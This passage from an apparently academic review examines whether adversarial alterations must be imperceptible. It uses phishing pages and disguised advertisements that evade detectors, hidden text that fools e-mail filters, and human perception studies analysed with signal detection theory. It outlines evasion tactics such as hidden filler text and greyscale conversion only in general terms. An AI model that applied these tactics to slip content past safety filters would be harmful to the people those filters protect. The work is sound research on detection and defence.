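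| Page | Judged to be phishing | Coded explanations that mention the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine page | 14% and 12% in the two groups | None to mention |
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% | None to mention |
| Phishing page with typos added | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Phishing page with a row of images added at the bottom | 50% to 56% | 8 of 61 |
| Phishing page that shows the password as the user types | 50% to 56% | 11 of 137 |
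| Phishing page with a new background image | 50% to 56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real page from the collection of 100 | 63% | Unknown, since nobody can be sure what the attacker altered |

People also called 14% of genuine pages phishing, so some of the 51% reflects a tendency to say "phishing" regardless of the page. People who had just read an introduction to phishing still accepted about half of the ordinary phishing pages as genuine. Three of the four laboratory alterations made no detectable difference.

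A distance that counts changed pixels would rate a new background as a larger alteration than a few misspelled words, but visitors hardly mentioned the background and caught the typos. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 5.6 times as high for a page with typos as for an ordinary phishing page.

The explanations probably understate what people saw. The researchers asked what had influenced the rating, so a participant could notice odd images at the bottom of a page but not mention them because they hadn't affected the rating. One participant cited a Norton certificate as a reason to trust a page in the group with added images. If an attacker adds something like this, visitors can see it and trust the page more because of it.

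Participants recognised the real adversarial phishing pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages, 63% against 51%. The tricks that confuse a detector may also make a page less convincing to people. Careless work could also explain the gap, since different people made the two sets of pages and participants' explanations for the adversarial ones mostly cited poor text and layout. Still, 37% of answers accepted the adversarial pages as legitimate.

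Participants had no genuine page beside the screenshot, so they could compare it only with their memory of the brand's website, which seems to have helped little. In the same study, people who said they sometimes or often visited a brand's site had about 16% lower odds of a correct answer than those who rarely or never did. Draganovic and colleagues also found that people who knew a brand were easier to deceive. Both research teams found the result surprising, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect overconfidence.

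Later work exploits the same inattention to attack logos, which many detectors use to identify the brand. Hao, Diwan and colleagues based their attack on the observation that users can overlook large changes to a logo as long as it keeps its meaning. A phishing page therefore has to be inconspicuous, as the scenario questions imply, but its alterations can still fall far outside any norm ball that researchers would call imperceptible.

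### Advertisements for readers who want to understand them

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied sexual images that advertise illicit products and services. Advertisers distort these images to get them past platforms' automatic screening. The researchers downloaded about four million images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, and found more than 4,000 of these distorted advertisements.

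Their software first kept the images that contained text or a QR code. It then located the people in each image and checked each person separately for explicit content, so that distortion elsewhere in the picture mattered less. It reported an image if this check found explicit content and at least one of four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, did not flag it. Of the images it found, 35.6% got past all four.

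The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred the images, or converted them to grey, which removes the skin colours that some detectors look for. The researchers say that people can clearly see the distortions, but this is their own observation, not a test result. In their slides for a talk on the work, they contrast these images with the nearly indistinguishable adversarial examples in the research literature and with images so noisy that they mean nothing.

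An advertiser cannot distort an image that far, because the image has to attract viewers and tell them how to get in touch. All 250 examples the researchers first collected by hand carried contact details. Some advertisers disguised these as well, using jargon, emoji or characters that sound like the intended ones. An interested reader can work them out, but text-recognition software may not. Some QR codes had an unusual design that three common scanning programs could not detect, but the scanner in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, read them every time.

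Nobody asked readers whether they could understand the advertisements, but the way people used the images suggests that they worked. One campaign posted 1,325 images to promote more than seven mobile apps, and some images reappeared with the original contact details erased, apparently because other advertisers had taken them.

This collection has an advantage over the phishing pages because the search software did not look specifically for distortion. It could therefore also have found faint noise that misled a detector, unless the noise also misled the software's closer check on each person. But the requirement that at least one detector miss the image is weak, because detectors make ordinary mistakes and might have missed some of these images without any alteration.

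### Text that only the filter reads

Readers of an illicit advertisement may be willing to decode a disguised word, but victims of phishing have no reason to. The typos in the experiment show that visible changes to text make it harder for an attacker to deceive the reader. Some phishers hide the text they add to their e-mails from the reader.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents publishes short summaries, many of them written by software. One summary, *Conversation Overflow Attacks Exploit AI Email Security to Enable Phishing* (2024), describes phishing e-mails that contain harmless text the recipient does not see. A filter reads this text along with the phishing text and may let the message through. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises a later count by Barracuda, which sells e-mail security. Barracuda found more than a million phishing e-mails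 with such hidden text, and reported that attackers use large language models to produce them in bulk.

The figure comes from a vendor through a machine-written summary, and it counts e-mails that contained the trick, whether or not they got through because of it. It is still good evidence that the method is widely used.

Hidden text is unusual because it can be invisible to people and still change the machine's input a great deal. If the text is well hidden, a recipient would see the same message with or without it. An attacker can add a few words or several paragraphs, so a defender who took "imperceptible" to mean "small" and assumed a limit on the number of changed words would leave out many of these e-mails.

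The recipient never has a version without the hidden text, so the attacker does not need the two versions to be indistinguishable. Visible paragraphs of unrelated conversation would look odd in a message about an unpaid invoice, and hiding them is an easy way to avoid suspicion. The advertisers' emoji and the phishers' hidden paragraphs both get text past a machine, but only the phishers are also trying to deceive the reader.

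### Attacks that left no record

Visible alterations may dominate these collections only because people find them more easily. In a phishing detection system like the one Draganovic and colleagues describe, analysts review pages that the detector is unsure about. They would never see a page that a well-aimed perturbation had led the detector to confidently treat as harmless. The two researchers who listed the tricks on the 100 pages did so by eye, so they would have missed faint noise in a logo.

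Evidence from recipients has a similar gap. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed ten months of messages that had passed every security layer at five companies. They could study these messages only because recipients had recognised and reported them, so any message that deceived both the filters and its recipient would be missing.

Public databases contain even less evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, point out that few real AI security incidents are reported, and that published reports omit too much about the company and its system for anyone to investigate the attackers' motives. They combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents into a database of 32. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing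 AI security incidents* (2024) says that such incidents do not seem to be widespread so far. Yet one company's detector sent thousands of phishing pages to its analysts in a single month. Databases of a few dozen incidents evidently miss nearly all such cases, whether or not people could see the alteration.

A small calculation shows how much the gap could matter. Suppose that 30% of attacks used invisible alterations. If these entered the record as often as visible ones, a collection of 100 attacks would be almost certain to contain some. If they entered it only a twentieth as often, their share of the record would be

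0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2.1%

and a random collection of 100 would contain none about 12% of the time. If investigators could not recognise them at all, finding none would say nothing about how common they were. The inspection of the 100 phishing pages is close to that last case for faint noise, while the search through four million images is much less exposed to it.

The objection is weaker for hidden text. Recipients cannot see it, but anyone who examines the message's code can, which is how investigators found it in more than a million e-mails. Noise in an image leaves no such obvious trace. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after an attack, and concede that attackers may be computing gradients even though no one can prove it yet.

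Even apart from the recorded attacks, there is reason to think invisible perturbations are uncommon, because attackers often cannot see the model or get its outputs quickly. Facebook's spam detection, one of the case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attackers who send many trial inputs. The final decision comes with a delay, so an attacker may not know which message caused it, or whether a machine-learning model was involved.

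Expertise can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were secret, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used fewer queries, but they were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so an attacker who is paying for people's time might prefer the third-placed team's attack.

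The same researchers also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thinks the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common mark by which defenders could recognise them all, rather than computing an adversarial example. On his account, attackers do care about going unnoticed, but they need to hide the resemblance between one attack and the next, which a norm ball around a single original does not measure.

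The claim about gradients is still made in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with systems that watch network traffic for intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of evidence that real intruders have used gradients, so it adds no new evidence to the earlier search. It also supports the claim independently by arguing that outsiders can neither access a deployed model's gradients nor query these systems.

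Missing records make it much harder to estimate how often attackers use invisible alterations than to judge whether they need them. A modest number of documented successes with visible alterations is enough to show that attackers in a given setting don't need invisible ones. Such successes are reasonably well documented for phishing. Pages with visible defects escaped the automatic block, and many people accepted them, including people on the lookout for phishing. For illicit advertising, the researchers showed that the images got past detectors, but the evidence that they reached customers is indirect.

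These attacks succeeded against the filters in use at the time. Apruzzese and colleagues note that simple tactics attackers have known for decades can still defeat a modern detector. If detectors could handle blurred and missing logos, attackers would have to change their methods. Some might turn to subtler alterations, but they could equally turn to other visible ones, since their victims would still not have the genuine page to compare.

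None of these collections contains an attack on someone who compared the adversarial version with the exact original by eye, such as a curator checking training pictures against a source copy. The argument for requiring indistinguishability in that case therefore rests on the scenario alone, and the field evidence neither supports nor weakens it.

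## Testing whether people can tell the altered input from the original

A curator who checks training pictures against their sources can compare the two versions. To test whether an altered picture would get past such a curator, researchers show volunteers the altered picture and its original and count how often they can tell the two apart. The raw percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on both what volunteers see and how willing they are to report a difference. Cautious volunteers answer "same" unless the difference is obvious, and eager ones report differences even between identical copies.

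### Discriminability and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception experiments, measures how well an observer can tell altered pictures from clean ones separately from how readily they answer "altered". It assumes that each look at a picture leaves an impression whose strength varies, even if the picture stays the same. The observer answers "altered" when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the difference between the average strengths of the impressions that altered and clean pictures leave, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the observer cannot tell them apart.

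Two proportions are enough to estimate it. The hit rate H is the share of altered inputs that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean inputs that people call altered. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The second quantity, c, measures response bias. It is 0 for a neutral observer, positive for one reluctant to say "altered", and negative for one who says it readily.

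Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer who says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one. H is 0.783 and F is 0.35, so d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 ≈ 1.17. By the formula above, c is −0.20, a slight bias toward saying "yes". Landy instead measures the cut-off from the average impression without a signal, which gives 0.385 for the same answers, so values of c from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers define it the same way.

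Laidlaw and colleagues' results change after this conversion. Their participants answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, and this rate is used as F for every budget.

| L∞ budget | "Different" answers for altered pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 0.26 |
| 4/255 | 11% | 0.51 |
| 8/255 | 39% | 1.46 |

The volunteers wanted strong evidence before they answered "different" (c is about 1.0), so the mostly "same" answers at 8/255 don't show that most people saw nothing. Equally able people with a neutral cut-off would have caught about 77% of the altered pairs, but they would also have called about 23% of identical pairs different.

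Even 1.46 is probably too low, because the formula for d′ is meant for experiments that present one stimulus at a time. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, call this the A–Not A or yes–no design. Someone who compares two pictures has two noisy impressions and may judge how much those impressions differ. *An area theorem for the same-different experiment* (1999) analyses this strategy and describes it as suboptimal.

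The gap between two impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression. If the volunteers used this strategy, they must have answered "different" only when the gap exceeded 2.89, because they called just 4.1% of identical pairs different. For 39% of altered pairs to exceed the same cut-off, d′ has to be about 2.5. Both estimates are rough because they pool the answers of many people with different cut-offs, but a paper that reports d′ from same-or-different answers should state which model it used.

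### Making people choose

In a forced-choice test, volunteers see the altered picture and its original, know that exactly one of them is altered, and must say which. If they see no difference, they are right half the time. An observer who picks the picture with the stronger impression is right in this proportion of trials:

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The √2 appears because the observer is again comparing two noisy impressions.

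With a d′ of 1, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(0.707), or about 76%. Researchers usually set the visibility threshold at 75% correct, halfway between chance and perfect performance. Since z(0.75) is 0.674, the threshold corresponds to a d′ of 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95. An alteration at threshold is therefore still visible enough for people to identify it three times out of four.

Percent-correct scores from different test designs are not comparable. An observer with a d′ of 1 and a neutral cut-off gets 76% right in two-alternative forced choice, but only 69% when judging one picture at a time.

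Landy points out that people can favour a position in this test, such as the second of two pictures shown in sequence, although researchers often describe the test as free of bias because nobody can favour the answer "altered". Someone with a d′ of 1 who leans towards the right-hand picture might catch 89% of the alterations on the right and 58% of those on the left. Their overall score would then fall from 76% to about 73%. Researchers can correct for this by putting the altered picture on each side equally often and calculating d′ from the separate rates for each side. In this example, the person answers "right" 89% of the time when the altered picture is on the right (H = 0.89) and 42% of the time when it is on the left (F = 0.42). The formula for d′ then gives 1.41, and dividing by √2 recovers the true value of 1.

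A more serious problem is that volunteers may see a difference without knowing which picture was altered. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that alters a product's photograph so that an online shop recommends the product more often. They showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and altered photographs, for five seconds each, and asked which was the original. They scored each picture by how often people chose it, and took a score of 0.5 to mean the two versions were completely indistinguishable.

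The attack passes the whole photograph through an image generator, which could slightly change its colours or textures throughout. People might then see clearly that the two versions differ but be unable to tell which is the original. Averaging over pairs can also hide opposite results. If people nearly always chose the original in half of the pairs and the altered version in the other half, the average would be close to 0.5, although they could see a difference in every pair.

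One remedy is to also show a labelled copy of the original and ask which of the other two pictures matches it. This design needs its own formula because the observer now compares three impressions.

### Identical pairs, time and layout

Volunteers who are asked whether two pictures are the same or different don't have to know which is the original, but their answers are useless unless some of the pairs are identical. The attack in *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shifts pixels slightly within the main object instead of adding noise. More than 20 volunteers saw the clean picture on the left and several others on the right, and said whether each matched it. They answered "same" for 88.98% of the pictures made by this attack.

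This leaves about 11% of answers as "different". The headline figure of 89% doesn't determine d′ by itself, because d′ also depends on how often people said "different" for the clean copies that the researchers mixed in with the altered pictures. If that rate was also 11%, d′ is 0. If it was 5%, the simple formula gives 0.42, and if it was 1%, it gives 1.10.

Volunteers in that study also compared pictures from several attacks in one display, including an older attack whose pictures they identified as changed more than 90% of the time. A faintly changed picture might look unchanged beside a badly distorted one.

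A researcher who tests several budgets needs only one set of identical pairs if all the pairs are mixed at random, because volunteers who don't know which budget they are looking at cannot adopt a separate cut-off for each. The proportion of identical pairs still matters, since Landy notes that people say "yes" more readily when signals are common. In theory, this changes c but not d′.

Careful volunteers may never call an identical pair different, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is infinite. Landy describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). Zero false alarms in 20 identical pairs then becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%.

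The way the pictures are shown determines how much volunteers have to remember. When two pictures are side by side, people look back and forth and compare what they see now with what they saw a moment ago. When the pictures alternate in exactly the same place without a gap, the altered parts flicker, and people can notice this without remembering anything. A blank screen between the pictures removes much of this advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues showed the pictures one after the other for one second each, which left volunteers little time to search.

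Ling and colleagues gave participants five seconds, to match the time shoppers typically spend looking at a product. Liu, Zhou and colleagues allowed 100 seconds for each picture and let people zoom in freely, which is closer to what a suspicious curator would do. The right limit depends on the attack scenario, and a short one makes any alteration harder to notice.

### Noise hidden in the busy parts of a picture

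In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) observed that noise is easiest to see on plain surfaces. They therefore restricted a standard attack, which changes every pixel in many small steps, to regions where the brightness varies a lot. They expected people to overlook the changes there.

The experiment used 80 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and altered each one with both the standard attack and the hidden one. Both attacks were set to reach 99% confidence in a wrong label, with no tight limit on the size of the change, so the result does not apply to attacks restricted to a norm ball with a radius such as 8/255.

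Each of the 35 participants judged 240 pairs in random order. The original was paired with itself in 80 of them, with the standard attack's version in another 80, and with the hidden attack's version in the remaining 80. Each pair appeared side by side for five seconds, and participants had unlimited time to click "Identical" or "Different".

People almost always clicked "Identical" when the two inputs were identical. They clicked it far more often for pairs from the hidden attack than for pairs from the standard attack, so hiding the noise made the alteration harder to notice. But people could still tell some of the hidden alterations from their originals. A statistical test rejected, with a very low p-value, the hypothesis that they called the hidden attack's pairs identical at least as often as pairs that really were identical.

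Yet Göpfert and colleagues conclude that the hidden alterations are "not perceived as differing from their respective originals". The mistake may come from their analysis, which also compared each attack with a 50% line that they treat as random guessing. The hidden attack came out above that line. Guessing produces 50% in a forced-choice test, but in a same-or-different test, people who see no difference would answer "Identical" as often as they do for identical pairs, which here was nearly always.

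Suppose people answered "same" for 80% of pairs containing the hidden attack and 98% of identical pairs. Both rates are well above 50%, but the hit rate H is 0.20 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.02, so the simple formula gives a d′ of 1.2, which is above the customary threshold of visibility.

The study is well designed, with identical pairs, random sides and enough time to look around the picture. It supports calling the changes "barely perceptible", as the researchers' discussion does, better than "imperceptible", the abstract's word. The test may also have been harder for the attack than a single encounter would be, because participants saw 160 altered pictures that all aimed at the same wrong label, and the researchers observe that people quickly learn to recognise the patterns these attacks leave.

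### Protective noise on photographs of faces

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes adding noise to pictures to protect them. The noise is meant to stop others from using a few photographs of someone to train an image generator to make new pictures of that person. The researchers wanted to show that people cannot see the noise.

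Twenty-six volunteers compared original photographs with their protected versions at three L∞ budgets. For each budget, they saw 30 pairs side by side, made from three photographs of each of ten people, which gave 780 judgements. They were asked "Which image is perturbed?" and could choose the first, the second, or "both images are the same". They answered correctly 35.0% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

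Xu and colleagues call 35% accuracy on a three-choice task "statistically identical to random chance" and conclude that noise at 4/255 is visually indistinguishable. A volunteer who picks at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. But as they describe the study, every pair consisted of an original and its protected version, so "both the same" was never the right answer.

Because the two pictures always differ, the guessing rate depends on how people answer when they see no difference. Someone who answers "both the same" every time scores 0%, while someone who guesses between the two pictures scores 50% on average. The 33% figure holds only for people who choose at random among all three answers, and a volunteer who sees no difference has no reason to do that.

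The table shows how much this matters, assuming that people either see the alteration and answer correctly, or miss it and respond in one of two ways.

| Budget | Correct answers | Pairs in which people saw the alteration, if they otherwise always answered "same" | The same, if they otherwise picked at random among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 61% | 41% |
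| 16/255 | 88.3% | 88% | 82% |

At 16/255, both assumptions imply that people usually saw the noise. At 4/255, the estimate of how often they saw it ranges from almost never to about one pair in three, depending on the assumption, so the study cannot support the claim of indistinguishability at the budget where that claim matters most.

The researchers could narrow this range using the answers they already have, by splitting the 65% of answers that were wrong into "both the same" and choices of the wrong picture. People who guess between the pictures should pick the wrong one about as often as the right one. If 33% of all answers named the wrong picture, nearly all of the 35% correct answers were probably luck. If only 5% did, people saw the alteration in about 30% of the pairs.

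Xu and colleagues also report scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 from Thurstone's Case V model, which places items on a scale using people's pairwise comparisons. They present these scores as complementary evidence, but converting the proportions of correct answers to z-scores gives −0.39, 0.27 and 1.19, so the scores add almost no information. A score of zero corresponds to 50% correct, the guessing rate for two choices, whereas the researchers' argument about chance assumes three. In an ordinary two-choice test, a negative score would mean that people tended to mistake the original for the altered picture, but here the unusable third answer is enough to produce one.

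The researchers could repair the design by dropping the third answer, "both the same", which would leave an ordinary forced-choice test with a guessing rate of 50%. Or they could keep that answer and include identical pairs, so that it is sometimes right. How often people choose it on those pairs would show how readily they say two inputs are the same.

Independent data give some reason to expect a faint effect at 4/255. The answers that Laidlaw and colleagues collected at that budget yield a d′ of 0.51, which predicts about 64% correct in forced choice. Their pictures weren't close-ups of faces, though, and noise may be easier to see on smooth skin.

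### Which observers a pass covers

An attack passes the test if volunteers shown both pictures can't tell them apart, but the result applies only to those volunteers, pictures and viewing conditions. Someone who has more time or knows what the attack's patterns look like may do better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the differences between their pictures by 30 to make them visible in a figure. A curator who has both files could do the same and detect any alteration, even one that volunteers missed.

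Whether an alteration passes also depends on where the researchers set the limit. If they accept anything below the 75% threshold, they accept alterations with a d′ of up to 0.95. When a curator compares ten pictures at that limit with their originals, d′ grows by a factor of √10 if the impressions are independent and the curator combines them perfectly. The curator could then tell which of two sets of ten was altered about 98% of the time. An attacker who plants many pictures therefore has to make each alteration much harder to notice than an attacker who plants only one.

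A score that doesn't differ significantly from guessing is weak evidence that people can't tell the altered input from the original, because a small study can miss a real difference. Showing that d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two apart, is negligible requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every value of d′ large enough to matter.

An altered image needs to pass this test only when the opponent has the original, as the curator does, or when the owner of a protected photograph won't accept a visible change. Otherwise the test is stricter than necessary, because an image that fails it may still keep its label and avoid suspicion, as with the photo filter. Shoppers normally have no original to compare, so a product picture that Ling and colleagues' volunteers easily told from its original might still have worked for the attacker.

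## Testing whether people notice an alteration when they have no original

Shoppers who see an altered product picture can compare it only with other listings, and guards and dataset inspectors usually don't have the original either. To test whether such observers notice alterations, researchers can show volunteers a mix of altered and clean pictures, one at a time, and ask whether each one was altered. The formulas for d′ and c apply directly to this design. The researchers have to choose which clean pictures to include and what, if anything, the volunteers may compare the pictures with.

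### The same attacks shown to three groups

Liu and colleagues' study of noise and photo filters tested whether people notice an alteration without seeing the original, both with and without clean pictures for comparison. It also included a side-by-side test. Half of its 20 attacks alter an input to fool a trained model, and the other half plant a backdoor. The study applied all 20 to six image collections: ImageNet, tiny photographs of objects, German traffic signs, and three sets of digits on varied backgrounds. Students completed 1,526 questionnaires of 20 items each, giving about 10,000 answers per group.

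Each group represents someone who might check the images. The group with the originals represents the owner of a dataset, the group with three clean images represents someone who merely knows the dataset, and the group without a reference represents a novice who downloads things from the internet. A tenth of the pairs shown to the group with the originals were identical.

| | Exact original beside it | Three clean images from the same collection | No reference |
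|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images detected | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| d′ | 2.33 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Liu and colleagues report the percentages. The last two rows are calculated from those averages and don't appear in their paper. For the group with three clean images, z(0.622) is 0.31 and z(0.1246) is −1.15, so d′ is 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46 and c is −(0.31 − 1.15)/2 = 0.42.

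People without a reference detected more altered images than people shown three clean images, but they also flagged clean images almost twice as often, and their d′ was lower. Their higher detection rate therefore comes from response bias, meaning they were readier to call any image suspicious. At its d′ of 1.46, the group shown three clean images would have caught about 77% of the altered images if it had flagged clean images as often as the group without a reference, which caught 67.9%.

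The d′ value for the side-by-side group is only approximate. Under the model for same-or-different answers, it is about 3.7, which makes the drop to 1.46 even larger. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on which formula is used.

The smaller drop, from 1.46 to 1.18, is less secure because the rates are averages over very different collections, and averaging very different rates lowers d′. In ImageNet, people flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images in every group. In MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of colour photographs, they flagged 30.3% when they had clean examples and 48.8% when they didn't. If people had a d′ of 1.46 in each of two collections, but flagged 5% of clean images in one and 49% in the other, the averages would be 68% detected and 27% wrongly flagged, which gives a d′ of only 1.07. If they flagged 30% in the second collection, the result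 would be 1.25. Averaging could account for a good part of the drop between the two single-image groups. It's safer to conclude that taking away the clean examples didn't help people tell altered images from clean ones, and may have made them worse at it.

Liu and colleagues had expected the group without a reference to do worst. They note that this group flagged images more aggressively and wrongly flagged more clean ones, but say their results reject the claim in earlier papers that adversarial examples are likely to escape novices who don't know the data. The claim is wrong about the detection rate, since novices caught more altered images. It has more merit if the novice has to act on the answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are altered. At the rates in the table, someone with three clean examples would catch 62 altered images and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean ones, while someone without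 a reference would catch 68 and wrongly flag about 2,350. A novice who had to investigate every flag would soon stop trusting them.

### What a reference teaches people

How much the original helped people varied greatly between attacks. People detected the photo filter 98.6% of the time beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it. With the average false-alarm rates, its d′ falls from about 3.8 to between 0.7 and 0.9 for people shown three clean images instead, and to between 0.3 and 0.4 for people shown none. WaNet, an attack that bends the image slightly, was already hard to spot beside the original, at 28.5%. Its detection rate was 17.8% with clean examples and 32.6% without, but d′ was 0.2 to 0.3 in both cases, so people could barely tell these images from clean ones. More than 98% of answers in all three groups flagged a conspicuous square pasted into the image.

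Ordinary noise attacks fell in between, and their detection rate dropped from 62% to 49% with clean examples. Noise produces a grainy texture that people can recognise in an image they've never seen before, at least against a plain background, whereas a filter only changes colours, which people can't know without the original.

People also learn from clean examples what is normal in a collection. A digit on a patch of a photograph looks odd to anyone who doesn't know that all the images in MNIST-M are like that. Three clean examples were enough to prevent many cases of people mistaking such images for altered ones. A researcher who wants to simulate an inspector familiar with the data should therefore show clean examples, and one who wants to simulate a stranger should leave them out. In both cases, the clean images in the test have to come from the same source as the altered ones. Otherwise,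 people could separate them by a difference between the sources, such as blur, without noticing any alteration.

### Images judged without clean ones among them

Some researchers show participants only altered images. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Camouflage* to test an attack that disguises a large alteration as something ordinary, such as stains on a stop sign or a price tag next to an object. In the digital part of the study, they compared it with a printed-style patch and with noise of up to 16/255 on the main object. 130 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw single images in random order and chose "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic" for each.

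The workers made 1,953 choices. They judged the patch natural 19.0% of the time, the noise 77.3% and the camouflage 80.7%. Duan and colleagues conclude that the camouflage is as stealthy as small noise, which is a fair reading because people judged both under the same conditions. But noise at 16/255 is not a strict standard, because Xu and colleagues' volunteers picked out the altered picture in 88.3% of side-by-side pairs at that budget.

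The paper reports no score for clean images, so there is no baseline for the 80.7%. If people had called 82% of clean photographs natural, the camouflage would have a d′ close to 0, and the attack would have succeeded completely. If they had called 98% of them natural, d′ would be about 1.2. Both scores are plausible. In the group without a reference in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people called almost a quarter of clean images suspicious, but fewer than 5.5% of those from ImageNet, which is also where Duan and colleagues got their photographs. The result for the patch holds without a baseline, because 19.0% is far below any plausible score for clean photographs.

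A grainy photograph can look natural and realistic, so people who saw the noise might still have chosen that answer. They might have answered differently if asked whether someone had altered the photograph. The question they were asked is a better test of whether an alteration would get past casual viewers than past someone checking for tampering.

The ratings also apply only to digital images. Duan and colleagues then printed and photographed their attacks, and in one of these tests the noise had to reach 128/255 to fool the model. They judged noise at that level much easier to see than the camouflage, but they didn't ask people to rate the printed versions. Passing drivers would see a physical stop sign, so ratings of printed signs would be better evidence.

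### One picture in five versions

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice noise at different budgets. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a service that finds study participants, and showed them photographs of birds with noise of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Participants said whether each photograph had noise. Before starting, they saw a clean photograph with a version at 8/255, then another with a version at 1/255, to show them that the noise could be hard to see.

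People missed nearly all the noise at 1/255. They noticed it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful. They also conclude that small budgets deserve more attention, particularly where a human operator could spot an anomaly.

These rates seem to conflict with the camouflage study, in which people accepted 77.3% of images with noise at 16/255 as natural. They are also higher than the 39% of "different" answers at 8/255 that Laidlaw and colleagues got from people who also saw the original. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Redgrave and Czajka's participants knew what kind of alteration to look for and had just seen an example of it, while Duan and colleagues' participants only had to say whether a photograph looked natural. Laidlaw and colleagues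 showed each picture for only one second.

Response bias may also have raised all the detection rates, because four out of five photographs in the survey contained noise, which encourages people to answer "altered". It can't explain the whole result, because the same people missed the noise at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka plot how often people said that clean photographs contained noise (the false-alarm rate), but they don't calculate d′. With a detection rate of 80%, d′ would be 2.1 if the false-alarm rate were 10% and 1.4 if it were 30%.

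The survey is hard to classify as a test without the original, because each participant saw the original of every altered photograph at some point in the session. Participants saw 50 photographs, made up of ten pictures in five versions, one clean and one at each of the four budgets. Nobody told them which version was the original.

Seeing the same picture repeatedly gives participants a weak, hidden reference. Someone who sees the same heron for the third time can remember that its background was smoother before. After seeing the 8/255 version, they may also know where to look for the noise, which makes it easier to find at 4/255. This helps less than a side-by-side test because they rely on memory and can't be sure which version was clean. Memory could also mislead them, since a version at 2/255 may seem clean after one at 8/255. The survey's rates therefore probably overstate what an inspector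 would notice in a photograph seen once, but nobody can tell by how much from the rates alone.

If the photographs were shown in random order, the existing answers could show whether seeing several versions of a picture helped participants detect the noise. A participant seeing a picture for the first time has no earlier version to remember. With 330 participants and ten pictures each, there are 3,300 such first viewings, or about 660 for each version. If people detect the noise as often in these as in later viewings, the repetition did not help them.

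A new study can avoid the problem by showing each participant only one version of each picture, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues did with phishing pages. The researcher then needs more pictures or more participants to get the same number of answers for each budget.

### Ratings instead of yes or no

Some studies ask people for a rating, which is more informative than a yes or no. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) alter portraits so that face-swapping software, which puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture, fails to copy the identity of the person in the portrait. Their method, AIR, changes the lighting on the face and adds faint noise. They asked 72 people to rate how noticeable the artefacts in the images were, from 1 to 5, and included unaltered originals.

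| Images | Ratings of 4 or 5 | d′, counting 4 and 5 as "altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 7.4% | – |
| AIR | 34.5% | 1.05 |
| CMUA, an earlier method | 61.1% | 1.73 |
| DA, another earlier method | 74.1% | 2.09 |

The d′ values are again calculated from the published percentages. This study is much more informative than the camouflage study because it includes unaltered originals. People gave high artefact ratings to AIR images almost five times as often as to the originals, although Lyu and colleagues conclude that AIR has a minimal impact on image quality. The d′ of 1.05 is slightly above the customary visibility threshold of 0.95.

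AIR also had the advantage of a lower noise limit. Its noise could change each colour value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 steps out of 255. In their main comparison, Lyu and colleagues allowed the older methods 0.05, or about 13 steps, to keep them effective, and AIR was still better at fooling the software. The ratings therefore show that AIR offers a better trade-off between protection and visible damage, but not that relighting a face is less noticeable than noise of the same size.

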